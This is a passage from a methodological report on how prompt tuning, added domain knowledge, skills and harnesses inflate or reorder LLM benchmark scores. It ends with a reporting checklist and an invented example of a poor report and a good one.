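Trying many prompts and reporting only the best one inflates a gain, even if nobody intends to mislead. For embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores were above the median score for plausible prompts. Developers may have reported scores from the prompts that worked best during development.

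Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for the size of this effect. Suppose an evaluator tries 16 versions of a documentation extract on 200 tasks. All the versions are equally good, but any two give different results on 14% of the tasks. The highest score will exceed the true pass rate by an average of

1.77 × √(0.14 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 3.3 points

where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 random draws from a standard bell curve. That is more than half of the 6-point gain in the earlier example. With only four versions, the factor is 1.03 and the excess about 1.9 points.

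The inflation can be much worse when a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and checks it on the same few tasks. Hu and Tang tested one such program, GEPA, on sorting questions into categories. When GEPA used 16 questions to choose among prompts, the score on those questions rose by 38.8 points, but the score on 600 new questions rose by only 19.2. On customers' questions to a bank, the corresponding gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. When GEPA used 256 questions to choose, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. None of these tasks involved programming, but Hu and Tang expect the additional randomness of agent runs to make the problem larger.

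More careful tuning can still lead to a wrong decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it exceeded their reference value by 1 to 3 points on average. In one set of 44 comparisons on mathematics, using that score to judge whether the tuned prompt beat the default gave the right answer only 21 times.

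Deciding task by task whether to use a skill is another way of tuning on the test. Zhang and Long tried withholding the skill on any task where the model passed at least 80% of its runs without it. This rule seemed to add 2.9 points, but it also seemed to add 4.5 points when they shuffled the labels of the runs so that skills could have no effect. On runs they had not used for the decision, it added 0.1. Part of the apparent benefit is luck. A model with a 70% chance of passing a task will pass three runs in a row about a third of the time, and its score under the rule is then perfect.

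Evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another, as the International Network recommends. They should also tune the bare prompt as much as the augmented one, or the gain will include the benefit of better wording. The second set has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still typically wrong by about 6 points.

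## Comparing and reporting models tested with different prompts

Domain knowledge helps some models more than others, so adding it to the prompt can change which model looks better. This happened on both SciCode-Verified and SkillsBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Without added knowledge | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode-Verified, whole problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 35.9 |
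| SciCode-Verified, whole problems | Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 20.3 |
| SkillsBench, in OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| SkillsBench, in OpenHands | GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |

On SciCode-Verified, the corrected set of 64 research problems, Gemini solved 33 problems without the expert background and Claude solved 37. With the background, Gemini solved 56 and Claude 50. Hu and colleagues ran each model once in each condition. By McNemar's test, Gemini's lead of six is significant at the 5% level only if Gemini solved every problem that Claude solved. Claude's lead of four can't be significant at that level, whichever problems each model solved. The runs therefore don't support a firm ranking of the two models in either condition.

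The evidence from SkillsBench is stronger, because it has 87 tasks with three runs each and the difference between the two gains is almost 19 points. With skills, GLM 5.1 also overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had led it by 13 points without them. Among the 15 models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenHands, skills moved GLM from eighth place to second and Gemini 3.5 Flash from fourth to ninth. A company that supplies its agents with good skills would therefore choose a different model from one that supplies none.

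### How far wording alone moves scores

Prompts can change a score substantially even when they add no domain knowledge. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five older OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. They used 27 prompts, covering every combination of three output formats, three descriptions of the model's role and three levels of urgency. The most urgent version described a production outage and threatened the reader's job.

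The difference between a model's best and worst prompts was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, 12.8 for GPT-4o and 31.7 for o3-mini. With the plain prompt, o3-mini came last of the five models at 59.8%. With each model's best prompt, o3-mini came first at 91.5%, about one problem ahead of GPT-4.1.

The o3-mini result should be treated with caution. Jadhav and colleagues call its plain score anomalously low, and they had to run the model at a different temperature and with a larger output limit than the others. They suggest that a required format complements the model's hidden reasoning. The code-extraction software may also have missed some code when the prompt set no format. An evaluator who gets a score this low should read the failed answers before reporting it.

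Adding examples to the prompt can also change which model scores higher. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran older models three times on each of 195 Python tasks. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 42.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 41.9%. When the prompt included two examples of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 led with 46.2% to GPT-4o's 43.6%. These differences amount to about one task and five tasks, so the study is better evidence that the two models were close than that either was ahead.

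Even trivial edits to prompts can change how models rank. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompts, such as adding typos or extra line breaks, altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order, even a swap between two nearly tied models, so it doesn't show that the rankings were useless.

To describe how much prompts matter, an evaluator can report the two measures in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). One is the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts. The other is Spearman's rank correlation between the orders that different prompts produce, averaged over all pairs of prompts. For K models without ties,

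ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (K(K² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For the 15 models in OpenHands, the squared changes in rank between the two conditions add up to 144, so

ρ = 1 − 864/3,360 ≈ 0.74

The order was therefore fairly stable overall, although GLM 5.1 moved six places. Someone choosing between two models should look at their scores in both conditions, because one of them can change a lot even when the correlation is high.

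### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

An evaluator can use one fixed prompt for all models or search for the best prompt for each. A fixed prompt takes little effort and is easy for others to reuse. It also prevents the evaluator from favoring a model by working harder on its prompt.

Using the same prompt for every model may favour some and handicap others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. With the standard prompt, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.2%. Because o3-mini reasons before answering without being asked, only Claude had been missing that step under the standard prompt.

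Searching for the best prompt avoids this handicap, and a program can do the searching. Aali and colleagues used an optimizer called MIPROv2, which works roughly as follows:

1. It runs the model on training questions and keeps successful answers as possible examples.
2. A language model proposes several versions of the instructions.
3. The optimizer tries combinations of instructions and examples on a separate set of questions and keeps the combination that scores highest.

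They tested six models on seven benchmarks, none of which tested coding, and compared the standard prompts with this optimizer and three other methods. With the best method for each model, scores rose by an average of 6 points, and the ranking changed on five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3-mini to 12.6 for the small model Qwen3 4B.

Some of the changes in rank were too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, o3-mini's 0.8-point lead became a 2.2-point lead for Claude, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. The optimizers never saw the test questions, but picking the best of several methods by their test scores slightly inflates every model's score.

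Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced most of the improvement, raising the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimizers reached 66.3%. If coding benchmarks behave similarly, an evaluator may get most of the benefit from one or two sensible prompts, without searching for the best prompt for each model.

Best-prompt scores can also mislead when some models' prompts have been tuned more than others'. *One prompt is not enough* reports that an embedding model's leaderboard position changed noticeably when it was given its best prompt and the other models kept their defaults. A developer could cause the same distortion without intending to mislead, by tuning the prompt for its own model and using the default for its competitors'. A fair prompt search therefore needs the same number of trials for every model.

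In a test of domain knowledge, the search should also leave the knowledge in the prompt unchanged. An optimizer that adds worked examples may give one model useful facts about a library and another model none, and their scores would then differ partly for that reason. The evaluator can prevent this by giving every model the same documentation and letting the optimizer change only the instructions and layout.

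The choice between the two remedies depends on the claim being tested. A researcher comparing how well models use the same manual can either fix the wording or tune it equally for all of them. A safety evaluator should search for each model's best prompt. A buyer who will use one company-wide prompt should test with that prompt, even if it suits some models badly. A buyer who can adapt the prompt to the chosen model should let each candidate have its own. If the budget allows, reporting both a fixed-prompt score and a best-prompt score shows readers how much of a model's lead depends on the prompt search.

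### Harnesses and other elicitation choices

The harness can matter as much as the documentation. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software repair tasks. Their simple harness gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with this harness, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

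Some of this 29-point gap may come from domain knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues write that the best harnesses often include prompts written for the particular benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. These instructions are procedures, like the ones in a skill. The best harnesses also tend to use more computing power, for example to generate several solutions and select one. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, so we can't tell from it whether the procedures alone would have helped more than a good manual.

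Pimpale and colleagues dealt with the gap by making two forecasts of AI agents' progress. The first used only results from their simple harness, which tested the models under similar conditions, but the models could probably do better. The second also used the best public results, which are closer to what the models can do but come from many different harnesses. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the first forecast was 54% and the second was 87%.

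On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was small because people had put much less effort into improving harnesses for Cybench. The best public score therefore depends partly on how many people have tried to raise it, and a model that few people have worked on may look weaker than it is.

Newer models can still be sensitive to the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One harness had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it make a complete plan before using any tools, and another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The questions are general assistant tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding.

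On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if those runs count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only about 6 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so the differences may not come entirely from how the harnesses organized the work.

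Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. But rankings may be more stable than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness changed the models' scores but left their order stable.

### Comparing scores from different studies

Readers often have to compare published scores that come from different prompts. Correcting for the difference, for instance by subtracting the 10 points that documentation added in another study, is unreliable because the effects of prompt changes are not always additive. Jadhav and colleagues measured how requiring the JSON format, assigning an expert role and adding mild urgency each affected GPT-4o-mini's score. Adding up these effects predicts a score of 85.4% for all three together, but the model scored 73.2%. A correction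 taken from a different model or benchmark would be at least as uncertain.

Even nominally identical conditions can give different scores. Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study with GPT-4o, using three of the same prompting techniques on the same 195 tasks. Their scores averaged 6.5 points lower, a difference as large as many of the gains from documentation. They had added a limit on answer length and reached the model through an intermediary service, but they do not establish what caused the difference. An evaluator comparing a new model with a published score should therefore rerun the older model if it is still available.

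Two models can sometimes be ranked even when only one was given documentation. Suppose model A solves 75% of a set of tasks without documentation and model B solves 70% of the same tasks with it. A is better in both conditions as long as documentation lowers neither model's score, which the reader has to check. B would then solve at most 70% without documentation, and A would solve at least 75% with it. If B had solved 80%, the reader could not tell from the two scores which model was better in either condition.

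### What published papers leave out

Readers can make these checks only if papers describe how the models were tested. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often papers do this. They began with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers reporting tests of named language models on applied tasks. It also extracted details from the full text of 4,766 of these papers. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check the model's more subjective judgments.

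Papers often described their prompts but rarely gave the rest of the setup. In the full texts, 71.9% of papers reported the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Among coding papers, 2.4% did so, but only 5% gave the date of the test, compared with 28% of medical papers. The audit did not assess the quality of the prompting strategies, so these figures do not show how far the tests underestimated the models.

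Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models trailed the best public model at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of this gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. The audit is therefore good evidence that papers tend to test models behind the best available ones, but weak evidence about how far behind. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any experiments, so the audit can't show how many conclusions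 would change with a newer model or a better prompt.

To illustrate how such omissions could add up, they estimate that nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools and switching off reasoning, would reduce a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9%. This estimate is much less reliable than the audit. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on that benchmark, and those three steps also change the model. The calculation also multiplies the losses as if they were independent, although the experiments on GPT-4o-mini show that prompt effects can interact.

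### A reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They treat three items as essential: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. VERSIO-AI covers supplied documents only under its general items on retrieval and prompting, so a paper that tests knowledge augmentation needs to report more detail. The checklist below combines the main points of VERSIO-AI with the controls from earlier sections.

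| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the score is about work from memory, work with supplied materials or performance in use |
| Model | Exact version, how the evaluator accessed it and the dates of the test |
| Settings | Reasoning mode and effort, temperature, output limit and attempts per task |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, web access, and limits on time or tokens |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, exclusions and corrections |
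| Prompts | Full text of the bare and augmented prompts for each model |
| Domain knowledge | Source, author, length and version of the material, and who or what selected it |
| Delivery | Whether the evaluator pasted it in, a search retrieved it or an agent had to open it, and how often the agent did |
| Leakage | How the evaluator checked for answers, and what the check found |
| Prompt search | Number of versions tried for each model and condition, and the tasks used to choose among them |
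| Results | Both pass rates for every model, the gain, tasks won and lost, number of runs and margins of error |
| Control | Pass rate with irrelevant text of the same length |
| Cost | Tokens or money per task in each condition |

A short article can give the model, the material, both pass rates and the number of runs in two or three sentences and put the rest in an appendix. The full prompts matter most, because readers can check them for leaked answers or missing specifications that the evaluator overlooked.

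### The same result reported badly and well

The models and numbers in this example are invented. A poor report might read:

> Documentation makes AI better at signal processing. Model B solved 70% of our tasks, well ahead of the 61% published for model A.

The 61% comes from model A's developer, who tested the model without documentation, so only model B had help. The report also omits model B's score without documentation, so readers can't tell whether the documentation helped. Using the word "AI" generalizes one model's result to all models.

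A better report of the same experiment would read:

> We tested whether two models can write signal-processing code when they have the relevant reference pages. We ran model A (version of September 14, 2026) and model B (version of October 2, 2026) through their developers' interfaces on November 3–7, with reasoning set to medium and no tools. Each model attempted 200 tasks three times in each condition, with one answer per attempt. For each model and condition, we tried eight prompt wordings on 50 other tasks and used the best one. Without documentation, A solved 58% and B 49%. With the public reference pages for the functions each task needed, about 900 tokens per task, A solved 66% and B 70%. With irrelevant text of the same length, they solved 57% and 48%. Documentation improved B's score by 13 points more than A's (95% interval 5 to 21), but B's four-point lead with documentation is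 uncertain (−2 to 10). We chose the pages by hand, so a product that has to search for them may do worse. We searched the pages for code from the reference solutions and found no matches beyond function names. Documentation raised the cost per task from 2.0 to 2.6 cents for A and from 1.1 to 1.5 cents for B. The appendix contains all prompts, settings and results for each task.
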